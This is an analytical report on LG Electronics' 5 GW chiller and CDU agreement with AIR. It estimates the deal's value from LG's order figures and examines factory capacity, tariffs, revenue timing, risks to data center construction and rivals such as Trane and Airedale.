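A CDU's rating in megawatts depends on how much flow the servers need, so comparing CDUs by megawatts alone can mislead buyers. NVIDIA asks for at least 1.5 liters a minute per kilowatt. At that rate the coolant warms by about 10°C, which matches Parker's figures of 45°C in and 55°C out. LG's 2.6 MW unit would have to pump 3,900 liters a minute to cool its full rated load at NVIDIA's rate. nVent's unit pumps 500 gallons (1,893 liters) a minute. That is enough for 2 MW of Google's chips if the coolant warms by about 16°C, but for only 1.26 MW at NVIDIA's rate.

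### LG's hedge

LG can still sell coolant distribution units (CDUs) to owners who buy fewer chillers. If liquid carries 93% of the heat from 5 GW of computing, the sites need about 1,800 CDUs of 2.6 MW each, not counting spares. They need that many whether they have 2,500 chillers or 175.

LG has moved quickly to get NVIDIA's approval for its coolant distribution units (CDUs). Its 600 kW unit passed NVIDIA's tests in July, meeting more than 100 criteria. According to PCWPlus' *2,6 MW-os AI-adatközponti hűtőrendszert minősített az Nvidia az LG-től*, by October 1 the 2.6 MW unit had earned "DSX Ready CDU" status, which has requirements beyond those the 600 kW and 1 MW units met. 박 (2026) reported in *LG전자 김창태 CFO "AI 냉각 수주 3조 돌파…로봇부품 선점"* that LG's chief financial officer, Kim Chang-tae, told investors on October 28 that NVIDIA had approved all three sizes. The list LG announced in July also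 includes a 4 MW unit.

The approvals make LG eligible but don't bring it any orders, much like the "admission ticket" in the Korean headline of 조민교 (2026), *엔비디아 '입장권' 딴 LG전자*. According to the same article, Carrier, Motivair and LiquidStack already had approved products before LG did. NVIDIA calls its test program a "self-qualification suite", which suggests that manufacturers run at least some of the tests themselves.

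LG's hedge also doesn't cover the main outdoor equipment at a site without chillers, which is dry coolers. LG's July announcement listed chillers, CDUs and cold plates in its "chip-to-chiller" range, but no dry coolers. Trane's *Data Center Product and Offering Line Card* (2026) lists chillers, CDUs and a "trim cooler" that uses outdoor air.

LG could sell CDUs through AIR to the same owners who buy its chillers. 헤럴드경제 미주판 reported on their CDU talks but gave no quantity, model or date. LG would do best to settle those talks while engineers are still designing the sites, because the choice of CDU and the building's water temperature depend on each other. An owner who has chosen another maker's CDUs has little reason to switch after the chillers arrive.

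## How much is the agreement worth to LG?

LG has not published a price for the agreement, but its order figures suggest total sales of roughly 2.4 trillion won, or 480 billion won per gigawatt. This estimate could easily be off by a trillion won either way, because it is based on the assumptions that LG has counted the whole agreement among its orders and that AIR accounts for all of the recent growth in those orders. Spread over several years, this much revenue would greatly expand LG's chiller business but barely change the results of the whole company, which had revenue of 71.4 trillion won in the first nine months of 2026.

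### An estimate from LG's orders

A supplier's orders are the value of the work it says customers have contracted it to do. LG's third-quarter results statement, published in Thai as RYT9's *แอลจี โชว์ศักยภาพไตรมาส 3 เผยกำไรจากการดำเนินงานสะสมเติบโตแข็งแกร่ง 55.9%*, put cumulative orders for AI data center cooling at 600 billion won at the end of June 2026 and at more than 3 trillion won in the third quarter. If the whole increase came from AIR, the sum is simple:

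3 trillion won − 0.6 trillion won = 2.4 trillion won

2.4 trillion won ÷ 5 GW = 480 billion won per GW

That is about $350 million per gigawatt at 1,364 won to the dollar, the exchange rate implied by Ko (2026) in *LG Electronics to invest $110 mil. for chiller facilities in US, Korea*. Four days later, 헤럴드경제 미주판 converted a different figure at about 1,386 won, so amounts in won are safer to compare.

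The subtraction is valid only if LG started counting both totals on the same date. It probably did, because its results statement gives the two figures as one running total. But 헤럴드경제 미주판 described the 600 billion won as orders from the first half of 2026 alone. If the 3 trillion won also includes orders from 2025, when LG announced cooling contracts in North America, Latin America, the Middle East and Asia, the true increase was smaller.

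The resulting price is at least plausible. If cooling 5 GW takes 2,500 chillers of 2 MW each, LG would receive 960 million won per chiller, or 800 million won if the sites also buy 20% spares. The AI data center planned in Wanju County has a budget of 280 billion won for 20 MW, which scales to 14 trillion won per gigawatt. At 480 billion won per gigawatt, chillers would make up 3.4% of that. One small Korean project is a poor guide to American costs, but a share of 0.3% or 30% would have suggested an error in the estimate.

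### Did LG count the AIR agreement?

Read literally, the published reports mean that the 3 trillion won in orders doesn't include the AIR agreement. Orders had passed that amount "at the end of the third quarter", according to 박 (2026), in *LG전자, 가전·전장에 TV 회복…AI 냉각 누적 수주 3조 돌파*. The quarter ended on September 30, but 류 dated the signing to October 5, and 박 (2026), in *LG전자, 3분기 만에 영업익 4조…'코로나 특수' 때 1년치 벌어[종합]*, dated it to October 6.

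Even so, LG probably did count it. On October 2, two days after the quarter ended, 서 (2026), in *美 공장까지 띄운 LG전자…AI 냉각 '조 단위 수주' 채비*, reported that LG's talks to supply chillers to big North American technology companies were nearly finished, and that trillion-won orders were close. This suggests that LG did not yet have 3 trillion won of orders. On October 5, 헤럴드경제 미주판 still gave only the first-half figure, and reported that LG expected the total to reach several trillion won by the end of the year. Just 23 days later, LG announced that it had passed 3 trillion won.

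Kim Chang-tae, the chief financial officer, also linked the two on the October 28 earnings call. After the order figure, he described the new contract as a long-term supply agreement, not a one-off, 박 reported. The AIR agreement fits that description, though the report doesn't name AIR.

LG may have signed the agreement in late September and waited to announce it, which would explain the dates and fit the Korean reports that the subsidiary had signed "recently". Or LG may have given its total as of the earnings call and labeled it a third-quarter figure.

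The third possibility is that LG received 2.4 trillion won of other orders between July and September, and that AIR's order will be added to that total. In that case the estimate has no basis, and LG's cooling business is much larger than anyone has reported. LG would also have announced a contract it had not yet counted while leaving bigger ones unannounced, which seems unlikely.

### Other orders, or only part of this one

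AIR is unlikely to account for the entire increase. LG received about 600 billion won of orders in the first half, or 100 billion won a month. Three more months at that pace would add 300 billion won without AIR, leaving 2.1 trillion won for the agreement, or 420 billion won per gigawatt. The technology companies in the talks 서 described may also have placed separate orders, unless they are the customers AIR will supply.

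The order total also covers more than chillers. 이 (2026), in *LG전자, B2B·구독 '질적 성장'…데이터센터 냉각 솔루션 수주 3조원 돌파*, attributed the growth to both chillers and CDUs. LG and AIR were still discussing CDUs in October, so any CDU orders in the total presumably came from other customers.

The estimate could also be too low. LG will deliver in stages and may have counted only the purchases AIR has already committed to. If the orders so far cover 3 GW, the full 5 GW would be worth two-thirds more at the same price per gigawatt. The table shows the value of the whole agreement under different assumptions.

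| Part of the 2.4 trillion won increase that came from AIR | LG counted all 5 GW | LG counted 3 GW | LG counted 2 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 2.4 trillion won | 4.0 trillion won | 6.0 trillion won |
| Three-quarters | 1.8 trillion won | 3.0 trillion won | 4.5 trillion won |
| Half | 1.2 trillion won | 2.0 trillion won | 3.0 trillion won |

The highest and lowest values look least likely. At 6 trillion won, each 2 MW chiller would cost 2.4 billion won, which seems far too much. At 1.2 trillion won, each would cost 480 million won, which is cheap for a chiller with magnetic bearings, though perhaps possible in a very large order.

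If LG did count the agreement, a jump of this size is the best sign yet that AIR has promised to buy a minimum quantity or has already placed its first orders, because suppliers don't normally count purchases that a buyer is free to skip. It isn't proof, since companies have some freedom in how they define "orders", and LG has not explained its definition.

### What analysts and investors made of it

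The morning after the announcement, 윤 reported estimates that the contract was worth trillions of won, but named no analyst and gave no method. The Korean phrase, 조 단위, means 1 trillion won or more, so it fits 1.2 trillion or 6 trillion won as well as it fits 2.4 trillion.

At 9:02 that morning, two minutes after the market opened, LG's shares were up 15,000 won, or 6.9%, at 232,500 won. LG has about 163 million ordinary shares, so the rise added about 2.4 trillion won to the company's market value.

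The increase in LG's market value almost exactly matches the estimated sales, but this is a coincidence. Shareholders benefit from profit, not sales. If LG kept 10% of the price as operating profit, the whole agreement would earn 240 billion won before tax, over several years. Investors added ten times that amount to LG's value, so either they expected a lot more business to follow, such as CDU sales or similar contracts with other buyers, or they overreacted, as people often do in the first two minutes of trading.

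Brokers' target prices are even less help, because they value all of LG, including its televisions and its plans for robots. In June 2026, Citi set a target of 400,000 won and Bank of America set one of 350,000 won (신, 2026, *엔비디아 손잡은 LG전자, 피지컬 AI 타고 '40만원' 전망*). A month later, brokers raised their targets to at most 260,000 won (이, 2026, *LG전자, AI 신사업 기대감에 목표가 줄상향···"26만원 간다*). Both articles mentioned data center cooling as a reason for optimism, but they came out months before the AIR agreement.

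The brokers' reaction to the third-quarter results is more useful. LG had just announced that its cooling orders had grown fivefold, but only one of three brokers raised its target price and the other two kept theirs unchanged, according to 문 (2026), in *LG전자, 3분기 실적 부진에도 목표가 상향···AI 냉각솔루션 기대*. LG's operating profit for the quarter was 782 billion won, below the roughly 1 trillion the market had expected. Much of the shortfall came from LG Innotek, a subsidiary that makes electronic parts and is not involved in the chiller business. The two brokers may have thought the new orders only offset the weak profit, or they may have already included large cooling orders in their forecasts.

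### When do orders become revenue?

LG normally records revenue from an order only when the buyer takes control of the chillers, so it has to build, ship and hand them over first. A deposit brings in cash earlier but doesn't count as revenue until then.

LG's data center cooling orders start to count as revenue seven to nine months after they are placed, according to 이's report on the results, so most of the new orders should start to count in 2027. 문 reported that analysts expected revenue from them as early as the fourth quarter of 2026.

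Both can be right, because they probably concern different orders. Revenue from a chiller ordered between January and June 2026 would appear in LG's accounts between August 2026 and March 2027, while revenue from one that AIR ordered on October 5 would appear between May and July 2027. Revenue in the fourth quarter of 2026 would then come mostly from the 600 billion won of orders placed in the first half of the year, and from the large North American project that LG won in 2025 and began supplying in 2026.

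Under a long-term agreement, the seven to nine months presumably start again with each batch that AIR orders. A data center that opens in 2030 might not need its chillers until 2029, and LG would record nothing for them before then.

LG originally aimed to reach 1 trillion won of revenue from chillers by the end of 2027, and 헤럴드경제 미주판 reported that the company now hopes to do so sooner. The target covers the whole chiller business, which also serves customers such as hospitals and nuclear power plants.

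How far the agreement moves LG toward that target depends on the undisclosed supply period. The table divides an assumed total of 2.4 trillion won equally among the years of supply. For comparison, it includes the cooling division's third-quarter revenue multiplied by four and LG's revenue for the first nine months scaled up to a full year.

| Supply period | Revenue per year | Compared with the chiller target | Compared with the cooling division | Compared with all of LG |
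|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 800 billion won | 80% | 9% | 0.8% |
| 5 years | 480 billion won | 48% | 6% | 0.5% |
| 10 years | 240 billion won | 24% | 3% | 0.3% |

Over three years, AIR alone would bring in most of the target. But if LG only starts recording sales to AIR in the middle of 2027, it would record about half a year's worth by the end of that year, or 240 billion won on the five-year assumption. Its other chiller sales would have to make up the remaining 760 billion won. Reaching the target early would therefore depend more on orders LG won before the AIR agreement.

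### The costs have come first

LG's cooling division, Eco Solution, made an operating profit of 87.2 billion won on revenue of 2.17 trillion won in the third quarter of 2026. A year earlier, it made 132.9 billion won on almost the same revenue, according to Al Bawaba's *LG Releases Third-quarter 2025 Financial Results*. Profit fell by 34%, and the operating margin dropped from 6.1% to 4.0%.

In a report on the results, 박 attributed the 45.7 billion won decline partly to the cost of preparing for new orders. That is plausible, since a company has to hire engineers and prepare factories before it can deliver. But LG did not say how much of the decline this cost explains. Earlier in October, 박 had reported that LG was also thought to have paid for voluntary redundancies during the quarter, and some of that cost may have fallen on the cooling division.

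If AIR brings in 480 billion won a year and LG keeps 10% as operating profit, LG would earn 48 billion won a year, about as much as the division's profit fell in this one quarter. At the division's current margin of 4%, LG would earn only 19 billion won.

LG hopes for better margins from selling a wider range of equipment. On the October 28 call, LG Electronics told investors that its data center cooling revenue came mainly from chillers and that it planned to add CDUs and fan wall units, which are banks of fans that blow cooled air into a server hall. Selling a site all its cooling equipment could be more profitable than competing with several other makers to sell it one machine. LG has not yet reported the profit on any of these products separately, so it hasn't shown that a wider range would improve margins.

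Exchange rates could also reduce the agreement's value. LG's US subsidiary signed it and probably charges in dollars, while LG pays its Korean factory workers in won. If the won rose 5% against the dollar, 2.4 trillion won of sales would shrink by a little over 110 billion won. LG told investors that the won's recent rise had already made it harder to offset currency effects between its foreign sales and production costs, according to 박 (2026), in *LG전자, 연간 최대 이익 5兆 가시권…가전·전장 '쌍끌이'[종합]*.

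### Will the 5 GW be built?

AIR's customers need chillers only for the data centers they build. LG has not said how many of the projects that make up the 5 GW have land, permits, power and financing.

Getting power is often the slowest part of building a data center. A large site may have to wait years for a new substation or transmission line, so developers often apply for grid connections in several places and build where they get one first. If AIR reached 5 GW by adding up its customers' plans, it could have counted some projects at several sites even though each would be built at only one.

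Financing can fail even after a developer has secured land and power. Many developers borrow against long leases with cloud companies. If a tenant cuts its spending on AI or a lender tightens its terms, the developer may build the first two of eight planned halls and postpone the rest. LG would then lose the chiller sales for the postponed halls, even if no one officially canceled the project.

Local opposition has also become a serious obstacle. In *HVAC Manufacturers Respond to Growing Data Center Backlash* (June 2026), Gray put the data center investment delayed by community protests at $156 billion. Converting that to gigawatts requires guessing the cost per gigawatt. If a gigawatt costs $50 billion including AI servers, the delayed projects total about 3 GW. If the $156 billion covers only buildings and power equipment, at $12 billion per gigawatt, they total 13 GW.

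Either way, the amount is large compared with the growth in US grid connections, which Smith and colleagues expect to be 17.4 GW a year. But a delayed project may still open a year or two late, so the amount is not an estimate of how much capacity developers will cancel. It also excludes projects delayed only by problems with power or money.

Opposition to data centers has grown since June. On November 3, 2026, US voters sided against them in nearly every local ballot measure. CNBC counted 41 measures in 10 states that would restrict construction, as Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026).

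The votes came four weeks after LG announced the agreement, so neither company could have accounted for the results. But the votes are local, and a developer who loses in one town can try another. If AIR's customer moves a project to another county, LG may sell the same chillers a year later. Opponents complain about water use, utility bills and air pollution. LG's air-cooled chillers use almost no water on site, which largely resolves the first complaint, but they don't address residents' worries about electricity bills.

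A delay would usually cost LG less than a cancellation. If the 5 GW took seven years to build instead of five, LG would still sell 2.4 trillion won of chillers, but its yearly revenue from them would fall from 480 billion won to about 340 billion. If developers canceled a fifth of the capacity, LG would lose 480 billion won of sales, unless the contract obliges AIR to pay for machines it no longer needs.

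LG could also lose sales even if every project goes ahead. A site that cools its servers with 45°C liquid might install fewer than half as many chillers. At 960 million won each, 1,080 chillers would bring in about 1 trillion won, compared with 2.4 trillion for 2,500. Owners can switch to 45°C liquid while a site is still being designed, and delays in getting power or permits give them more time to reconsider.

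## Can LG deliver, and how does it compare with established chiller makers?

LG can probably build enough chillers for 5 GW of data centers if AIR takes delivery over five years or more. Three years would be hard because LG would need to build about 1,000 machines a year, including spares, which is close to the total output it once stated for its main chiller factory. LG's bigger weakness is its short record in North American data centers, where its rivals have far more machines in service and more people to repair them.

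### The Virginia factory and the Korean lines

Virginia's governor, Abigail Spanberger, announced LG's first US chiller factory on September 30, 2026, five days before LG announced the AIR agreement. LG will invest more than $63.9 million and create 164 jobs at a 352,000-square-foot building in Isle of Wight County, according to *LG Electronics to Build First U.S. Chiller Plant* (2026), a reprint of the governor's announcement. The factory should start making large air-cooled chillers, the type AIR is to receive, in the first half of 2027.

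The announcement describes the factory as an "assembly facility" in a building named 460 Commerce Center. That sounds like a developer's industrial building that LG will fit out, which would make the 2027 start more realistic than if LG had to construct a new one. LG would still have to install equipment and train workers, and new factories usually run slowly for their first few months.

The site is near Windsor in southeastern Virginia, several hours' drive from the data centers in the north of the state. 박 pointed to its good access to ports and highways, which lets parts arrive by sea and finished chillers leave by truck. The site and AIR's headquarters in Norfolk are both in the Hampton Roads region.

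LG's extra capacity in South Korea should come sooner. Ko reported that LG would add lines for air-cooled chillers and upgrade equipment at its Pyeongtaek and Changwon factories by the end of 2026. On the new lines, a conveyor carries each chiller through every stage of production. This is a change for LG, which used to describe chillers as made to order, "each individually crafted". Conveyor production suits data centers better than hospitals or office towers, because data center owners often buy dozens of identical machines.

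### Did LG raise its investment or add to it?

LG put the cost of this expansion at 150 billion won on October 1 and at 220 billion won on October 28. The larger figure almost certainly replaces the smaller one.

The two figures probably overlap, because both appear to include the cost of setting up the Virginia factory. Climate Control News reported that the 150 billion won was the total for Virginia, Pyeongtaek and Changwon. According to 박, LG's chief financial officer, Kim Chang-tae, said on the October 28 earnings call that the 220 billion won was for a production base in Virginia and new lines at Pyeongtaek and Changwon.

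The confusion comes from LG's results statement, as published by RYT9, which calls the 220 billion won "additional". The same sentence includes the US production base in that amount, so "additional" probably means on top of LG's existing factories rather than on top of the 150 billion won.

LG seems to have raised the budget in mid-October. *LG전자, 3분기 만에 영업익 4조…'코로나 특수' 때 1년치 벌어* (박, 2026) still put it at 150 billion won on October 8, three days after LG announced the AIR agreement. A 47% increase so soon afterward suggests that LG expects to need more machines than it had planned, though LG has not said the agreement was the reason.

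At 1,364 won to the dollar, Virginia's $63.9 million is about 87 billion won, which left 63 billion won for the two Korean factories in the first plan. If the Virginia budget hasn't changed, the Korean factories' budget has more than doubled, to 133 billion won. LG could have put some of the increase into Virginia, since the governor's figure was a minimum. Kim said LG would add more capacity in stages as orders grow.

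### How fast would LG have to build?

LG has not published output figures for the Virginia factory or the new Korean lines, in machines or in megawatts. The only available figure is an old one for the Pyeongtaek factory. LG Electronics' *Factory Highlights LG’s Confidence in the Potential of Chiller Technology*, written when that factory was new, puts its capacity at up to 600,000 tons of cooling a year, or 2.1 GW, across every type of chiller LG makes there, including large water-cooled machines.

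The table compares that output, assuming 250 working days a year, with the 2,500 to 3,000 chillers of 2 MW each that 5 GW of data centers may need.

| Delivery period | Chillers per year | Chillers per working day | Cooling capacity per year | Share of Pyeongtaek's stated output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 833–1,000 | 3.3–4.0 | 1.7–2.0 GW | 79–95% |
| 5 years | 500–600 | 2.0–2.4 | 1.0–1.2 GW | 47–57% |
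| 7 years | 357–429 | 1.4–1.7 | 0.7–0.9 GW | 34–41% |

The real rates would be higher because LG can't start delivering on the day it signs. It expects to book revenue seven to nine months after an order. If a five-year term began in October 2026 and the first chillers arrived in June 2027, LG would have to deliver the rest in about four years and four months, at 577 to 692 machines a year.

Judging by its floor space, the new Virginia factory could add at most 1.9 GW of cooling capacity a year, enough to supply the AIR projects in a little over three years. This assumes that it produces as much capacity per square meter as Pyeongtaek, which has 35,213 square meters to Virginia's 32,000. Virginia will probably produce much less, because air-cooled chillers are bulky for the capacity they provide.

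The number of jobs also suggests that the Virginia factory will depend on parts from Korea or from outside suppliers. If 120 of the 164 employees each worked 1,800 hours a year on the factory floor, and the factory built 600 chillers a year, they could spend 360 labor hours on each one. That might be enough to assemble finished parts, but it seems too little to make the coils, pressure vessels and compressors as well.

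LG can share the work among its factories, so delivering the chillers over five years looks achievable. Delivering them in three would leave little capacity for other customers, who had already ordered about 600 billion won of data center cooling by the end of June. The first chillers for AIR will probably come from Korea, because they would be due at about the time the Virginia factory is starting up.

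LG also risks having too much manufacturing capacity. Omdia expects the world's data center capacity to grow by 108 GW in 2027, but by an average of only 29 GW a year from 2028 to 2030, when it would reach 420 GW. If that were right, LG's US factory would open just as demand for new chillers peaked. But the 2027 figure looks too high, so the real slowdown may be much milder.

### What limits the supply of chillers

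A chiller maker can buy sheet metal and hire assemblers fairly quickly. Other parts of the work are harder to expand.

The compressor is the hardest part of a chiller to make. Its impeller has to be machined precisely enough to spin at high speed without vibrating, and magnetic bearings require sensors and fast electronics. Several chiller makers buy these compressors from Danfoss, so they all have to wait if Danfoss has a backlog. Airedale, the cooling brand of the American company Modine, for example, sells a chiller built around Danfoss's Turbocor compressor.

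LG seems to make its own compressors. It calls its magnetic bearing technology proprietary and tests impellers at Pyeongtaek, and LG전자's *B2B 공조사업의 첨병, 초대형 냉방기 ‘칠러’ 급성장* (2024) presents the company's own core components as a strength of its cooling business. LG therefore probably doesn't have to compete with other chiller makers for Danfoss compressors. But if its compressor line falls behind, LG would have to redesign and retest the chiller to use another maker's compressor.

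LG Electronics' *LG Opens New Scroll Compressor Production Line in Mexico* (2024) describes a compressor line closer to the US, in Monterrey. That line doesn't help with the centrifugal chillers AIR has ordered, because it makes scroll compressors, which squeeze refrigerant between two spiral plates and go into smaller machines.

Less is known about where LG gets the chillers' other main parts. An air-cooled machine needs a large area of condenser coil, and each joint in its refrigerant circuit has to hold pressure for years. The variable-speed drive uses power semiconductors that makers of electric cars and solar equipment also buy. One missing part can delay a whole chiller. In a post on its website about lead times, the waits between order and delivery, Airedale blames "component supply volatility".

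Testing can also hold up production. To test a 2 MW air-cooled chiller at full load, a factory has to supply 2 MW of heat to the chiller's water and keep the surrounding air as hot as a summer day. Testing 600 machines a year would fill 2.4 test rooms if each machine took one working day, and almost five if each took two. Pyeongtaek has six test facilities, but they are also used for other chillers. Buyers could reduce the demand for test rooms by asking for full tests on only a sample of identical machines.

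LG added a test bed for data center cooling at Pyeongtaek in 2025, as LG Electronics announced that April. Engineers can use it to test equipment in realistic conditions, which helps them develop products, but it doesn't show that LG has enough test rooms to check every chiller before shipment.

Factories need skilled workers to join refrigerant pipes without leaks, and data centers need skilled technicians to start up the chillers and adjust their controls. A conveyor reduces the need for skilled workers in the factory but not for technicians at the data center.

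### Tariffs on machines from Korea

The importer pays a US tariff as a percentage of a product's declared value. LG's US subsidiary would normally import chillers from Pyeongtaek or Changwon. It could absorb the cost or pass it on to AIR, depending on the contract.

LG's announcements about the Virginia factory and the AIR agreement give no tariff rate for chillers. The rate is hard for outsiders to estimate because in 2025 the United States extended its steel and aluminum tariffs to many products that contain those metals, so the cost can depend on how customs officials classify a chiller and how much metal it contains.

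A tariff could erase LG's profit on an imported chiller. Suppose, using invented figures, that LG expects a 10% operating profit before tariffs, or $70,000, on a chiller that sells for $700,000. If the declared import value is $600,000 and the tariff is 15%, LG's subsidiary would owe $90,000, and LG would lose money on the sale. If LG instead imported $300,000 of parts at the same rate and assembled the chiller in Virginia, it would owe $45,000 and keep some profit, provided that American labor didn't cost too much more.

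So the factory should reduce LG's tariff bill but won't eliminate it. Rivals that make chillers in the US also pay tariffs on imported parts and metal, which narrows the gap between them and LG. LG can avoid US tariffs on chillers for AIR's Canadian projects by shipping them directly from Korea to Canada.

LG Electronics (2026) said tariffs put pressure on its appliance and vehicle-parts divisions in 2025. But 박 reported that the chiller factory is not part of the large US investment package South Korea agreed to in its tariff negotiations. Faster delivery is enough reason for LG to build the factory.

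Shipping costs also favor Virginia. LG said on its October 28 call that war in the Middle East had raised freight costs in some regions (박, 2026, *LG전자, 연간 최대 이익 5兆 가시권…가전·전장 '쌍끌이'*). It expected the pressure on rates to ease from November and new ships to improve supply in 2027.

### What has LG sold so far?

LG has signed several data center contracts, but some of its best-known announcements are only plans to work together.

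In April 2025, DatacenterDynamics reported that Microsoft planned to use LG's cooling equipment in future AI data centers. The companies did not announce the size or scope of the deal. Microsoft's interest suggests that its engineers were impressed by LG's equipment, but it isn't evidence of an order.

The same report mentions an earlier, more concrete contract for more than 100 chillers, worth tens of millions of dollars. The AIR projects may need 25 to 30 times as many chillers.

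LG's first announced contract for a large US AI data center came in September 2025. Jo Juwan, its chief executive at the time, wrote on social media that the company had won the project, which was reportedly worth hundreds of billions of won, according to *Jo Juwan, CEO of LG Electronics, "Supplying Cooling Solutions to US AI Data Center"* (Cho, 2025). The English article says the chillers have "pre-cooling functions", probably a mistranslation of free cooling.

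This is the most relevant contract for AIR's customers because it involves American conditions and a similar feature. *LG전자, 북미서 5GW AIDC 냉각 수주…칠러 1조 목표 앞당긴다* (권, 2026) reports that in 2026 LG began supplying and installing equipment for a large North American project it had won the year before. That is presumably the same project. The report does not say how many chillers are in place or whether they are cooling servers yet.

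LG has a broader role in Jakarta, where it will supply an AI data center with equipment including chillers, several kinds of air-handling units and a building management system, according to LG Electronics' *LG Expands AI Infrastructure Footprint Across Asia* (2025). But the developer is a joint venture between the Indonesian company Sinar Mas and LG CNS, LG Electronics' sister company, so the contract is weaker evidence that LG can win against competitors. The chillers are also water-cooled and use a different refrigerant from the model AIR is buying.

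The Jakarta site was due to open in the second half of 2026. Ko described it on October 1 as still under development.

LG and the American manufacturer Flex plan to develop prefabricated cooling systems together under a memorandum of understanding, and Flex would offer them as part of its own data center platform (LG Electronics, *LG Partners With Flex To Expand Global Gigawatt Data Center Business*, 2025). Neither company has announced a purchase under the agreement. The partnership could give LG a second route to American customers, but only if the systems sell.

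| Project or partner | What LG has | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2025 | A stated plan, with no disclosed quantity | No order announced in the 2025 report |
| Large US data center, 2025 | A contract | Supply and installation under way in 2026 |
| 800 MW data center in the Middle East | Supply of chillers and other equipment | Under construction in September 2025 |
| Jakarta | A supply role for an LG affiliate's joint venture | Under development in October 2026 |
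| Flex, 2025 | A memorandum of understanding | Joint development planned |

LG has shipped data center chillers, but none of these reports describes a completed AI data center that runs on them. The model for AIR has even less of a record, since LG launched it on September 20, 2026. Some of its parts may have been used for years in earlier LG chillers.

LG has long experience with chillers in general. Cooling Post's *LG in global chiller push* reports that LG had made them for large buildings for nearly 50 years and expanded in 2011 by buying a Korean rival's chiller business for $134.4 million. By 2024, LG had also won orders from new battery factories in North America. Those orders show that it can supply large industrial sites there, but not that it can meet the demands of data centers, where a cooling failure can shut down the servers within minutes.

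### LG and its rivals

Trane sells air-cooled chillers at least as large as LG's is likely to be. It offers a 3 MW magnetic-bearing model and one of up to 2 MW with built-in free cooling. Airedale offers an air-cooled TurboChill of more than 3 MW and lists free-cooling versions of that range.

If LG's model provides 1.5 MW, a site needs twice as many as it would of Trane's 3 MW machines, which means more lifting, more pipe connections and perhaps more land. But the site loses less of its cooling when one smaller machine fails.

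| | LG | Trane | Airedale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest air-cooled magnetic-bearing chiller | Not published | More than 3 MW | More than 3 MW |
| US chiller production | From the first half of 2027 | Established | Established, in Rockbridge, Virginia |
| Announced expansion | About $160 million in the US and Korea | Not stated in its 2026 product list | $100 million for North American data center products |
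| Service in North America | Mainly through partners such as AIR | More than 6,000 data-center-trained technicians | Has announced expanded US data center service |

The investment figures are not directly comparable because LG's covers two countries, with only $63.9 million announced for Virginia, and Modine's $100 million may include equipment other than chillers. But both companies are adding capacity, so any shortage that helps LG now may ease by the time it reaches full production in Virginia.

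Carrier, Johnson Controls and Daikin also have a long head start in the United States. Each has factories there and sells chillers to commercial buildings as well as data centers, and Johnson Controls owns the York brand. Many engineers have specified their machines, and many contractors already know how to install them. Vertiv, by contrast, specializes in data centers and makes power equipment as well as cooling, so it can sell an owner more of the building's infrastructure in one contract.

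Delivery times are harder to compare because makers usually quote them for each project, and the times change with the order book. LG's seven to nine months from order to revenue covers building, shipping and handover, so it is a useful guide to LG's own pace. To know who is faster, a buyer would need written quotes from LG and its rivals for the same month and number of machines.

Service is LG's clearest disadvantage. AIR's companies employ 450 technicians, while Trane has 6,000 and says they have data center training. AIR's technicians work on many makers' equipment, so LG may have to train them on its magnetic bearings and controls. In Korea, LG relies on its maintenance subsidiary, Hiemsolutec. The Asia Business Daily's *Hiemsolutec Expands Chiller Maintenance Infrastructure* describes an expansion around Seoul, which doesn't help data center owners in North America.

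### Why would a buyer choose LG?

The best reason to choose LG is availability. If the established makers' order queues are too long for them to deliver in time, an owner may prefer a new supplier with open factory slots.

Reliable delivery dates matter far more to a data center's owner than a 5% or 10% discount on chillers, because a one-month delay would cost more than all the chillers, as roughly estimated here. A data center with 100 MW of computing needs about 60 chillers of 2 MW, including spares, which cost $42 million at $700,000 each. If its servers cost $3.5 billion and last five years, each month they sit idle wastes about $58 million of their useful life.

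This argument helps LG only if LG delivers on time. An owner who chooses LG to save two months would face a costly delay if problems at a new factory added three. LG's existing production in Korea gives it some protection, since the Pyeongtaek plant could supply chillers if the Virginia factory fell behind, though ocean freight and tariffs would add to the cost.

LG's chiller is also technically attractive, but mainly in cold places, where refrigerant free cooling saves the most. An owner in Texas has little technical reason to choose it over Trane's or Airedale's unless it is more efficient on hot days, and LG has not published its hot-day efficiency.

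Restart time may be a disadvantage for LG. Trane gives 43 seconds for its CenTraVac, compared with 180 seconds for LG's chiller. The comparison isn't quite fair because the CenTraVac is water-cooled, but some owners are used to restarts that fast.

Buyers can split their orders between chiller makers. A cloud company with ten sites could use LG's chillers at two and keep its usual supplier at the rest. That would reduce its dependence on either company and let it see how LG's machines perform through a summer and a winter before ordering more. Mixing makers within one building is less attractive, because the staff would need two sets of spare parts and the control system would have to coordinate machines that behave differently.

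A cautious owner would do well to start with a small order that includes penalties for late delivery, spare parts stored on site and LG-trained technicians nearby. If many owners did this, it would slow AIR's early orders and leave more of the 5 GW for later years, when the Virginia factory should be running normally.
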